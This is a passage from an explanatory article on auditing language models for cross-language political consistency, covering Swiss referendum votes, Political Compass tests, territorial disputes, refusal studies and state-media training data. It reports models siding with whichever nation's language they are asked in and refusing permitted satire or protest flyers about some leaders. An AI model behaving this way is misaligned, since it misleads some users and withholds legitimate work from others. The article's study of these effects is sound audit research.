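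With that correction, a model whose answers don't depend on the statements scores near zero on both axes and so looks moderate. The smallest model in the same study scored this way, with half of its answers pointing in the left-libertarian direction and half the other way, as random answers would. A small model that appears left-wing in English and centrist in Slovenian may just be worse at Slovenian.

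Refusals are also a problem because their frequency usually differs between languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the Political Compass in 14 languages. Unusable answers from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.5 in English and 29.3 in Russian. A table in the paper labels these figures as counts, which would be out of 62 statements, but the text gives them as percentages. Either way, the Russian score is based on far fewer answers than the English one.

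Leaving out refusals can badly distort an audit's results. In Barmettler's study, a model from the French company Mistral voted yes on 17% of the Swiss proposals in German and, apparently, on 82% in Romansh. But it gave no usable answer to 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 votes. If all the missing votes were no, the yes rate would be 48%, and if they were all yes, it would be about 90%. Even 48% is well above the German rate, so the difference between the languages is real, but it may be only half as large as it looked.

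Barmettler counted any ambiguous or long-winded reply as a refusal. This is common practice, but it doesn't distinguish between a model refusing to answer and one failing to follow instructions. Auditors should report true refusals separately, because answering a question in one language and declining it in another is an omission, like a leader telling one audience something and leaving it out for another.

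### Scoring the answers

Even numerical answers can be scored wrongly. In the original maths test, GPT-5 scored 17.6 percentage points lower in French than in English, partly because the scoring program expected English number formats and French uses a comma as the decimal mark. Fixing that alone gained about 10 points. After Peter and colleagues had also corrected the questions, the gap was 1.2 points, or three problems out of 250.

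In a large audit, another language model usually scores the free-text political answers. It should give the same verdict on the same content in any language, but existing scoring models often don't. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Fu and Liu gave scoring models the same correct answers in different languages. Agreement between the verdicts averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, according to a later review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

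The error can favour a language other than English. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had four scoring models choose the better of two answers in 419 pairs. When the same pairs were in Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English, between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts changed. All four models were most accurate in English. But when they compared an answer with its translation, they usually called it a tie, and when they didn't, they more often preferred the Chinese version. Some verdicts might also have changed if Yin had reworded the pairs in English, so language may not account for all the changes.

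Better instructions for the scoring model may help, but an auditor can't assume that the same instructions will work equally well for every model. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compares nine ways of instructing four scoring models in 27 languages and finds that the best one depends on the model.

Alali and colleagues avoided multilingual scoring by translating every answer into English first, but translation may turn a hedged sentence into a firm one. They also checked 60 randomly chosen labels by hand and found 58 correct. This is reassuring about the English answers, but a random 60 would contain only about ten answers to translated prompts, which produced 525 of the 3,117 answers. A better check would have native speakers score perhaps 50 answers from each language in the original language.

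### Subtracting the baseline

Once the answers have scores, the auditor can compare the languages. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in a share *p* of its English answers and a share *q* of its Spanish ones. Pick one answer at random from each language. They differ if the English one agrees and the Spanish one doesn't, or the other way round, so the chance that they differ is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two random English answers differ with a chance of 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two Spanish ones with a chance of 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of those two figures is the within-language baseline, which is how often the model disagrees with itself anyway. The central formula is then:

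**Between-language disagreement − within-language baseline = the part due to language**

| Agrees in English | Agrees in Spanish | Answers differ across languages | Answers differ within a language | Part due to language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 44% | 40% | 4 points |
| 95% | 20% | 77% | about 21% | about 56 points |
| 51% | 49% | about 50% | about 50% | almost nothing |

English and Spanish answers differ 44% of the time, but answers in the same language differ 40% of the time, so an auditor who reported only the 44% would alarm people for little reason. In the second row, most of the disagreement comes from the change of language.

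With two possible answers, the formula simplifies to (*p* − *q*)², the square of the gap between the two shares. Squaring makes moderate gaps look tiny. A fall from 80% to 60% adds only 4 points of disagreement, but it matters if millions of people ask the question. The auditor should publish both shares alongside the result.

The third row shows the danger of asking once at temperature 0. A model that slightly favours "agree" in English and "disagree" in Spanish would give those two answers every time, so it would seem to have completely reversed its position. Repeating the questions would not help, since the answers would hardly vary and the baseline would appear to be zero. Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made a model's answers more sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not remove its uncertainty. Barmettler used temperature 0 so that others could reproduce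 his results, but lists this as a limitation.

Asking each question many times also reduces the influence of luck. With 50 answers in each language, an observed fall from 80% to 60% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the true fall could be almost nothing. With 200 answers in each language, the margin is about 9 points. A long questionnaire makes false positives more likely. If an auditor tests 62 statements separately at the usual 5% threshold, about three will seem to differ between languages by chance alone.

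A difference that seems due to language may also come from something the translator changed. To measure the effect of wording, the auditor can rephrase the question within each language and use the disagreement between the versions as a second, stricter baseline. Gurgurov and colleagues, for example, put each statement inside 11 differently worded instructions. If answers to two English wordings differ as much as the English and Spanish answers do, there is little reason to attribute the difference to Spanish.

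The last step is to publish the prompts in every language, all raw answers (including refusals), the scoring instructions, the settings and the dates. Outsiders can then find mistakes, as Arabic speakers did with the Hamas children's programme. Readers can see the faulty Russian question only because Alali and colleagues printed it.

### Five models in English, Spanish and French

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) examines how much of an apparent language difference remains when the translation, the wording or the questionnaire changes. The researchers gave the official Political Compass questionnaire in three languages to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Qwen-2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Mistral Large. They put each of the 62 statements in a separate conversation, and the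 model had to reply with a single number for one of four options. They ran the questionnaire four times at a temperature of 0.5, and 3,711 of the 3,720 questions produced a usable answer.

These are the average scores. Lower numbers are more left-wing on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social one.

| Model | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
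| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

In French, GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of the five models, moved 4.8 points to the right on the economic axis and 4.2 points in the authoritarian direction on the social axis. Most of the others became more libertarian, and Qwen-2.5 hardly moved.

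As a baseline, the researchers measured how much each shift varied over the four repetitions and found a standard deviation of at most 1.09 points. They also redrew the list of statements at random 10,000 times to see which shifts depended on a few particular statements. Of the 30 shifts between pairs of languages, 13 stayed on the same side of zero in at least 90% of the redraws. Every shift that passed the stricter 95% test was more than twice as large as its variation between repetitions, so chance is a poor explanation for these shifts.

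The average shift between English and Spanish was modest, at 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis, about a tenth of the range of scores in the whole study. GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large, which moved in opposite directions, account for nearly all of the economic figure.

Modest shifts still changed how the models ranked against each other, because their English scores were so close. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four reversed order between English and Spanish on each axis. Between English and French, four pairs reversed on the economic axis and five on the social one. Mistral Large accounts for all four economic reversals in Spanish, because it was the least left-wing of the five on economics in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Some reversals mean little. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the English social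 axis, so another four repetitions might have swapped them.

### Changing the translation, the wording and the test

Answers might shift between languages because the official Spanish questionnaire differs in meaning from the English one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared all 62 statements before looking at any answers and marked ten as doubtful. Leaving those out did not change the direction of any robust Spanish–English shift, meaning one that had held up when they resampled the statements. They then made new Spanish and French versions with the translation program DeepL. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 statements differently from the official text, but the shifts were very similar, with correlations of 0.94 or higher, and 12 of the 13 robust shifts remained. Every comparison again had four or five reversals relative to English, although only three or four of them were the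 same as before.

Rewording the questionnaires made more difference. The researchers had DeepL translate each one into German and back, which changed most sentences but roughly kept their meaning. GPT-3.5's shifts in French remained large, at 2.6 points on the economic axis and 3.8 on the social one, but its 2.1-point move to the economic right in Spanish disappeared. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5, which had barely moved on economics between English and Spanish, now scored 1 to 1.9 points further left in Spanish.

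Spanish may have had little to do with that. The new wording also moved four of the models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right on economics in English. If a model's English score moves right and its Spanish score stays the same, the model looks more left-wing in Spanish. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions and don't attribute the change to wording alone. Still, rewording an English questionnaire seems to have moved the economic scores about as much as translating it into Spanish had.

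The pattern changed again with another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large were further to the economic left in Spanish than in English, and GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right. Only Mistral Large shifted left on both tests. The results also changed when the researchers told the models to answer as supporters of particular Argentine political movements. Qwen-2.5, which had no robust shift without an assigned identity, had robust shifts between English and Spanish under two of the five identities.

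The study therefore gives much stronger support to the general claim that language affects these scores than to any particular claim about which way a model leans in Spanish. Its main weaknesses are that it used few repetitions and only one rewording per language, and a single rewording can't show how much a typical one changes the scores. It also covers only three closely connected European languages, so it doesn't show what would happen in Arabic or Hindi.

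### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing on the same scale in every language. Suppose the Spanish for "strongly agree" sounded milder than the English, so people chose it more readily. Spaniards would then get more extreme scores than Britons with identical opinions, and a researcher comparing the two countries could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in opinion.

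On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 points to the right in Spanish, while Mistral Large moved 1.7 points to the left. Researchers therefore can't correct for translation by subtracting a constant from every Spanish score, which would work only if all five models shifted by the same amount. Either the models respond differently to the language, or they respond differently to details of the translation, and the study can't fully separate the two.

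Psychologists usually test for invariance by checking whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in each group. Levy Yeyati and colleagues didn't carry out a full test of that kind, but asked the more practical question of whether a comparison leads to the same conclusion in another language. In one of their appendix figures, economic and social scores had a correlation of only 0.23 in English, but 0.87 in Spanish and 0.93 in French. The higher correlations don't necessarily mean that the two axes had merged, because with only five models, one outlier can produce them on its own. GPT-3.5 was far from the other four models on both axes in French, and to a lesser extent in Spanish.

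Some broad conclusions hold across languages. All five models were on the economic left in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were on the libertarian side, so it is reasonable to call these models left-libertarian by the standards of this test. However, any claim that Mistral Large is less left-wing than GPT-4o needs the qualifier "in English, on the official Political Compass". The researchers also warn against concluding that a model holds different beliefs in different languages, since they measured only its scores.

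### Which differences are legitimate

Some answers should change with the language. A person who asks in French which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 15 or 112, while someone who asks in American English probably needs 911. Answers about the voting age, rent law or the legality of cannabis also depend on where the user lives. The model infers this from the language, and the inference can be wrong, because a Spanish speaker in Texas also needs 911.

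An auditor can make clear which country a question is about by naming the place in every version. If the prompt says that the user is in Madrid, the emergency number and the rent law should be the same in English, Spanish and Arabic. If they differ, at least one answer is wrong. Political statements often need a named place too. "The government should raise taxes" may refer to one government in English and another in Spanish, and a model could sensibly support higher taxes in one country and lower taxes in another.

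A model should give the same answer about whether an election took place or which army controls a town, wherever the user is. The user's location may explain a refusal, since some countries ban certain kinds of political content. But a ban applies within a country, whatever language the user speaks, so German law is not a good reason to refuse a German speaker in Argentina.

Differences in tone, politeness and choice of examples are mostly harmless, as they are in a politician's speeches. A Spanish answer about military coups may mention Chile where an English one mentions Turkey. But if the Spanish answer also leaves out one side's main argument, the difference is substantive. The auditor should decide before reading the answers which differences to allow, because almost any difference is easy to justify afterwards.

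## What multilingual tests of language models have found

Language models differ widely in how consistently they answer the same political question across languages. In a June 2026 test, Barmettler gave models the official summaries of 48 proposals from Swiss federal votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh and asked for a yes or a no. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 47 proposals (97.9%), while Mistral Large did so on 24 (50.0%).

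### Swiss votes in four languages

| Model | Same vote in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
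| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral's many refusals in Romansh make its 82% there unreliable and may also make the 50.0% too high. Barmettler left unanswered questions out of the comparison, so on about 20 proposals Mistral's answers only had to match in three languages. Answering in Romansh as well could have lowered its consistency but not raised it.

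Llama's result in Italian is more reliable because the model rarely refused. It voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian and on 54% to 65% in the other languages. Only Llama and Mistral had statistically significant differences between languages, which means chance alone would be unlikely to produce them.

Barmettler asked each question once at temperature 0, so he has no baseline for how much a model's votes vary within one language. But he also varied the amount of explanatory text, which gives a rough substitute. Between 81% and 96% of a model's votes stayed the same whether it saw the summary, the summary with background, or the whole booklet with arguments for and against. Changing the language changed Mistral's and Llama's votes far more than adding several pages did. It changed the votes of DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen about as much as extra text can.

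GPT-5.4's near-perfect score may partly reflect memorized results. These were real votes with published results, and its answers matched the voters' decision 97.9% of the time. A model that has memorized the results will give the same answer in any language. Barmettler checked whether models did worse on votes held after their release, when the results could not have been in their training data, and found no significant drop. But the two results he gives are for Command A and Llama, each based on eight such votes, so they provide little evidence about GPT-5.4.

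The ninth model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, is missing from the table because it refused 98% of the German questions. It refused only 54% of those in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. When Gemini was given the full booklet, its refusal rate fell to 13%. Grok, by contrast, answered nearly all of the short versions but refused between half and three-quarters of the French questions and about a quarter of the German ones when given the longer texts.

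French-speaking cantons in Switzerland often vote differently from German-speaking ones. The models' French and German answers also differed, but not on the same proposals as the cantons' votes. With 48 votes, however, Barmettler had only about a 55% chance of detecting a modest relationship.

### Five Western European languages

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found much smaller differences. They tested models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. They gave the models each statement in several wordings and collected 30 answers to each wording, so a single odd answer could hardly affect the result.

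The researchers began with 15 mostly small models and dropped nine whose answers were too sensitive to wording. The remaining six were Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Overall, the models' positions were not significantly more left-wing or right-wing in any of the other four languages than in English. Differences between models were much larger than differences between languages.

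A few differences between languages did appear on particular issues. Answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than those in English. When Weeber and colleagues looked at each model separately, only Command R, Aya and GPT-3.5 had significant differences between languages, and only on the environment and the welfare state.

A model that gives similar political answers in five languages may have one position that it expresses in all of them, or it may have learned five separate positions that happen to agree. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues gave Phi-3.5 and Llama further training in English only. They trained one copy of each model to answer from the left and another to answer from the right, using 20,000 examples for each direction. The examples were based on statements from English-language party manifestos, and each paired an answer to encourage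 with an answer to discourage. If the positions were separate, only the English answers should have changed.

Training shifted both models' answers in all five languages. The shift was larger in the versions trained to the right, because both models had started on the left. After that training, Llama's answers on the welfare state differed significantly between languages, but on most issues its answers shifted similarly across languages.

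This is good evidence that political training in English spreads to other Western European languages, at least in two small models. Gurgurov and colleagues found something similar. They used English texts to identify internal signals in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguish liberal from conservative writing, then strengthened or weakened those signals as the model answered. This also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But in one setting, pushing the Turkish answers in the liberal direction raised the average number of useless replies from 0.6 to 32.8, so some of the apparent shift there may come from missing answers.

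*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) also found that language mattered less than the choice of model. The study tested models on German political statements and their English translations. On its measure of left-wing bias, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged 9%, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and larger ones averaged 22%. Translating the statements into English shifted the score by 3.5 points, according to Barmettler. It also produced more definite answers, which may partly explain why the scores looked more partisan.

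### Wider sets of languages

Gurgurov and colleagues found many more differences in their 14 languages, which included Turkish, Persian, Russian and Slovenian. The larger Aya Expanse model, with 32 billion parameters, had significantly different social scores on the Political Compass in 53 of the 91 language pairs and significantly different economic scores in 44. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the fewest differences, with 16 social and 13 economic.

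English answers were usually among the most left-wing and libertarian. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were the main exceptions to the left-libertarian lean. The smaller Aya model's Turkish answers fell in the authoritarian right quarter of the compass. The larger Aya model averaged 24.8 unusable answers in Persian, compared with 0.7 in English, which could explain part of the Persian result. Unusable answers can't explain the Turkish result, because both Aya models answered nearly all the Turkish questions.

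The researchers conclude from the rising number of significant pairs that larger models develop more finely differentiated political positions in each language. Their own charts suggest that the larger model's differences may instead be smaller but easier to detect. The larger Aya model's scores lie closer together than the smaller one's, with nearly all the languages in one tight cluster. A statistical test can pick up smaller gaps if a model's answers vary less from one run to the next. For example, a half-point gap between two languages is hard to detect if each score varies by two points between runs, but clear if each varies by a tenth of a point.

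Their 11 wordings also can't rule out an effect of translation, because they varied only the instructions, not the translated statement. If the Turkish version of a statement is slightly harsher than the English, it will be harsher in all 11 runs, and the difference will look reliable.

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, covered 33 languages and also reported a strong effect of language. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, tested languages that most audits ignore, such as Punjabi. They found a liberal lean across models and languages, most consistently in English and other languages with a lot of digital text. Depending on the language, Gemini 1.5 Pro's economic score ranged from −1.0 to 1.75 and its social score from −2.1 to 0.77, so both crossed the centre.

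The same results include scores for BERT-large, which make those ranges harder to interpret. BERT-large is a much older model that fills in missing words instead of holding a conversation. The original version was trained on English text, so it presumably understands very little Punjabi. Yet its economic score varied by 2.0 points between languages and its social score by 1.9, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of Gemini's variation. A good part of the variation in such tests may therefore be noise from models that can't understand the question. The scoring was also uncertain in places. In one set of Punjabi answers, the scoring method assigned low confidence to 21 of the 62 results.

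Comparing two chatbots within each language also hints at which languages are difficult. *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini had very similar Political Compass scores in Spanish, Italian and German, but very different ones in Persian, Turkish and Slovenian. In Persian, ChatGPT scored 2.26 on the authoritarian side of the social axis and Gemini 3.33 on the libertarian side. Persian, Turkish and Slovenian were also among the four languages that stood out in the 14-language study, which used other models. Models may have less training text in these languages, or the official translations of the questionnaire may be odd. Both studies used the Political Compass, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

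### Why the results disagree

The most obvious difference is the choice of languages. Weeber and colleagues tested five closely connected languages with plenty of training text, and left out all four languages that Gurgurov and colleagues singled out. Weeber and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but also predicted that a language with less training text would probably not behave differently from English. Mistral's votes in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers, are a counterexample, even after a generous allowance for the refusals.

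Languages can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama's strangest results in the Swiss test were in Italian, but Weeber and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested an earlier and much smaller Llama in Italian. The two models may differ, but the studies also measured different things. Barmettler counted how many individual votes changed, while Weeber and colleagues measured how far left or right the answers were on average.

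A model can change many of its votes between languages without favouring either side. Suppose it accepts two of five left-wing proposals and two of five right-wing ones in German, but all ten in Italian. An average of left and right answers would show no difference, while a count of matching votes would show that six had changed. Llama's 94% yes rate in Italian looks like this kind of change. The 48 proposals included plenty from both sides, so the rate is hard to describe as a political opinion, but an Italian speaker who asked how to vote would still have received different advice from a German speaker.

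The averages can also hide political changes. If a model moves left on migration and right on taxes when the language changes, its overall position may stay the same. This is presumably why Weeber and colleagues found more differences when they looked at single issues.

Weeber and colleagues removed nine models whose answers were fragile so they could be confident that the remaining six had fairly stable positions. But this probably also removed some of the largest language differences, because a model that changes its answer when someone rewords a question in English is also likely to change it when the question is translated. People who use the excluded models would still encounter those differences.

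Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and their results for it are closer than their conclusions suggest. The five-language study found no significant differences between languages before the extra training. In the 14-language study, the model's social scores differed significantly in only 19 of 91 language pairs.

Two studies of GPT-3.5 suggest that results depend heavily on the questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the model moved several points to the right on the Political Compass when tested in French. Weeber and colleagues also tested it in French, using nearly four times as many statements and several wordings, and found that its answers differed between languages on only a couple of issues. The two teams may also have used different versions of the model.

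These comparisons suggest that a recent, capable model will usually give similar answers to ordinary policy questions in major European languages. This is less certain for weaker models and smaller languages. The studies use different units to measure how much language matters, so averaging their results into a single figure would be meaningless.

### Disputes in which each side has its own language

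The two sides of a territorial dispute often speak different languages, such as Turkish and Greek, unlike the sides in debates about taxes or the environment. A model that favours the side whose language it is prompted in would tell each group that its own country is right. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test by Li and others (2024) of whether models gave consistent answers about disputed territories across languages.

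Alali and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models and a broader set of disputes. Seven of their nine models could answer the translated questions: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek. Seven of their issues involved two sides with different languages, which gave 49 combinations of model and issue. In 18 of these (36.7%), the model's answers supported opposite sides in the two languages. For example, GPT-4o-mini's answers on the Aegean islands dispute supported Greece when it was asked in Greek and Turkey when it was asked in Turkish.

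For each language, the researchers took the majority answer across three wordings of the question. Three answers are too few to rule out chance. If a model picks the same side 80% of the time in both languages, the majority will go to the other side about 10% of the time, so the majority answers in the two languages will differ in about 19% of comparisons by chance alone. The observed rate of 36.7% is well above that, but some of the 18 reversals could easily be due to chance.

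The English answers help show which differences between languages may be due to chance. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models changed sides or stopped being neutral under at least one English rewording, so a difference between the Indian and Pakistani languages would be weak evidence that language affects the answer. On the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in all three English wordings, so its switch in Turkish is harder to attribute to chance.

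The study also tried other ways of changing a model's mind, which makes it possible to compare them with translation. These are the totals for the seven models that answered in other languages:

| Change to the question | Changed positions | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating it | 30 of 126 | 24% |
| Adding an argument for the opposite side | 27 of 168 | 16% |
| Adding arguments for both sides | 25 of 168 | 15% |
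| Reversing the way it is framed | 15 of 168 | 9% |

Translating the questions changed the models' positions more often than the other methods did, but the comparison is uneven. Where a dispute involved two languages, a different answer in either language counted as a change, so translation had two chances to produce one. On the other hand, the translated questions left out general topics such as the role of religion in politics, on which each of the seven models changed its position under at least one of the other methods.

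The models also differed widely. Translation changed DeepSeek's position on seven issues and Grok-3-mini's on one.

The answers about the war in Ukraine did not follow the pattern. All seven models took Ukraine's side in English, and none changed sides in Russian or Ukrainian, even though the Russian translation of one question was faulty. Six of the seven consistently said that Crimea belongs to Ukraine. No model gave up the view that Palestinians are oppressed, whatever the language or argument. The prompt language seems to matter most when a model has no firm position to begin with, as with a group of islands that gets little attention outside Greece and Turkey.

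A forced choice between two countries may miss subtler changes. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Oleg Smirnov in which a model analysed contested political documents, and the ideological framing of its answers flipped between Russian and Ukrainian. Both findings could be right. A model can answer in both languages that Ukraine is justified, yet in a page of analysis describe the same group as activists in one language and agents of foreign influence in the other. A reader would probably notice the framing more than the verdict.

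Casualty figures are a stricter test, because two different numbers for the same event can't both be right. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular air strikes. Its figures for Israeli strikes were about a third higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, and its figures for Turkish strikes showed a similar difference between Kurdish and Turkish. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old and couldn't search the web, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest. An auditor could repeat the test cheaply with current models.

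Models can also favour a country when the language stays the same. Salnikov and colleagues described 109 historical events, each with two opposing national views, and asked four models which view was correct. The published prompt is in English. In disputes between the United States and China, which covered only 14 events, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time and GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose it 71% of the time. GigaChat-Max also chose the American view over the Soviet one 64% of the time, so a model's country of origin does not reliably predict which country's view it will choose.

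When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that it was "a Chinese patriot" and should answer from the Chinese perspective, it chose China's view 95% of the time instead of 19%. An instruction can therefore change the answers a lot even when the language stays the same, though the model was only following the instruction.

### Refusals without a change of language

Some of the largest gaps between languages are in how often a model refuses to answer. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), as cited by Barmettler, found that Google's chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, so those rates no longer describe a current product. They could also mislead readers into thinking that models are cautious about authoritarian leaders only in those leaders' own languages.

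The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows that this caution also appears in English. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. It sent all its questions in English from an address in Australia. Its requests included a protest flyer criticising a leader or government and a satirical limerick.

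Half of the requests concerned Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other half concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The models refused 34% of the requests for a flyer or limerick about the first group and 14% of those about the second. The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers, including those to its other questions. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic classification of refusals in 97% of the cases they checked.

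Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Other models refused to write one against leaders such as Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause, which the Board does not claim to know.

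Concern for the user's safety could explain part of the result. The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model might respond as if the user were there and could go to prison for handing out the flyer. A warning would make sense in that case, and a cautious refusal would at least be understandable. This explains refusals of the limerick request less well, because that request mentioned no protest. The headline figures combine the two requests.

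The models' advice reflected the same concern for safety. The Board also asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, whether to support a leader or government, and whether that leader or government had done a good job. The models refused these questions about equally often for both groups of countries. When they answered, they more often advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the legal and physical risks, and more often recommended supporting the governments of the permissive ones. This did not mean that the models favoured the Saudi government, but a user who wanted encouragement to criticise it would have received less.

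The Board picked clear examples of restrictive and permissive countries, so its figures don't show how models treat the many countries in between. It also used the models directly, without the extra filters a company might add to its own chatbot. It deliberately tested only in English, so its results don't show whether the gap would be wider in Thai or Arabic. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) contrasts the Board's work with a study in Nature that did compare languages.

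An auditor could combine the two designs by asking about several leaders in several languages. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests to mock King Charles and 40% of requests to mock the Thai king in English, and 15% and 70% in Thai. The gap between the two kings is already 30 points in English, before the prompt language changes. In Thai it is 55 points, so switching languages adds 25. An auditor who asked only about the Thai king would attribute the whole rise from 40% to 70% to special protection for him in his own language, even though refusals for King Charles also rose by 5 points.

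## Why a model's answers change with the language, and whether that resembles a double message

Language models tend to give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They may pick up this difference from their training text, since people write different things about China in the two languages. The later phase of training, which often relies mainly on English, could also matter. So could government rules, search results in the user's language, or a tendency to match answers to the views expected of a Chinese speaker.

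Researchers can't tell which of these causes is responsible just by comparing the answers. They have to change one cause and keep everything else the same, which they have so far done mainly for the two phases of training.

### State media in the training text

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, presents six studies of how a government's newspapers might influence a chatbot's answers. Nature published the paper in May 2026.

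| Study | Method | Main result | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for Chinese state-coordinated media | 3.1 million matching Chinese documents (1.64%) | Descriptive |
| 2 | Ask commercial models to complete phrases from that media | Expected ending 3–10% of the time | Descriptive |
| 3 | Train the model Llama-2-13b on more of that media | More favourable than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons | Experimental |
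| 4 and 5 | Ask commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Raters found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons | Shows an effect of the prompt language, not its cause |
| 6 | Compare language differences with press freedom in 37 countries | Local-language answers favour the government more where the press is less free | Correlational |

State-coordinated media means news text that a government scripts or directs and that many outlets carry. In the first study, the researchers searched CulturaX for five-word sequences that also appear in such text. The match rate was 1.64%, about 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, it reached 24%. Those documents matter most when someone asks about Xi Jinping, because a model learns little about him from text on unrelated subjects.

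According to Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), text from state-controlled media spreads through reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the wider information environment. A developer who blocked official sites would still collect the copies.

Commercial developers seldom publish their training text, so in the second study the researchers tested finished models for traces of state media. They gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase and checked whether it produced the second half. The models completed state-media phrases at least as often as phrases from the general web. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's website, describes a fairly lenient scoring rule, under which an ending can count even if about a third of its characters are wrong. A model might therefore get credit for guessing the end of a slogan, though it could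 guess well only if it had been trained on plenty of official prose. The test is good evidence that commercial models learned from state media, but it doesn't show that this changed their political answers.

The third study tested that directly, using Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta that anyone can download and train further. The researchers trained copies of it on scripted state media, on state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, or on general web text, then compared their answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions about China asked in Chinese in almost four comparisons out of five. If the training had made no difference, that share would have been about half.

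*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, gives an example. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. After the extra training, it answered that China is a democratic country.

The experiment shows that state media can cause such a change, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. The researchers advise caution because recently added documents influence a model more. A commercial developer would mix the same documents with far more text of other kinds. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that general web text also made the model more favourable, although scripted media had the strongest effect. The effect of state media is therefore better measured by how much it exceeded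 the effect of general text than by the whole rise above 50%.

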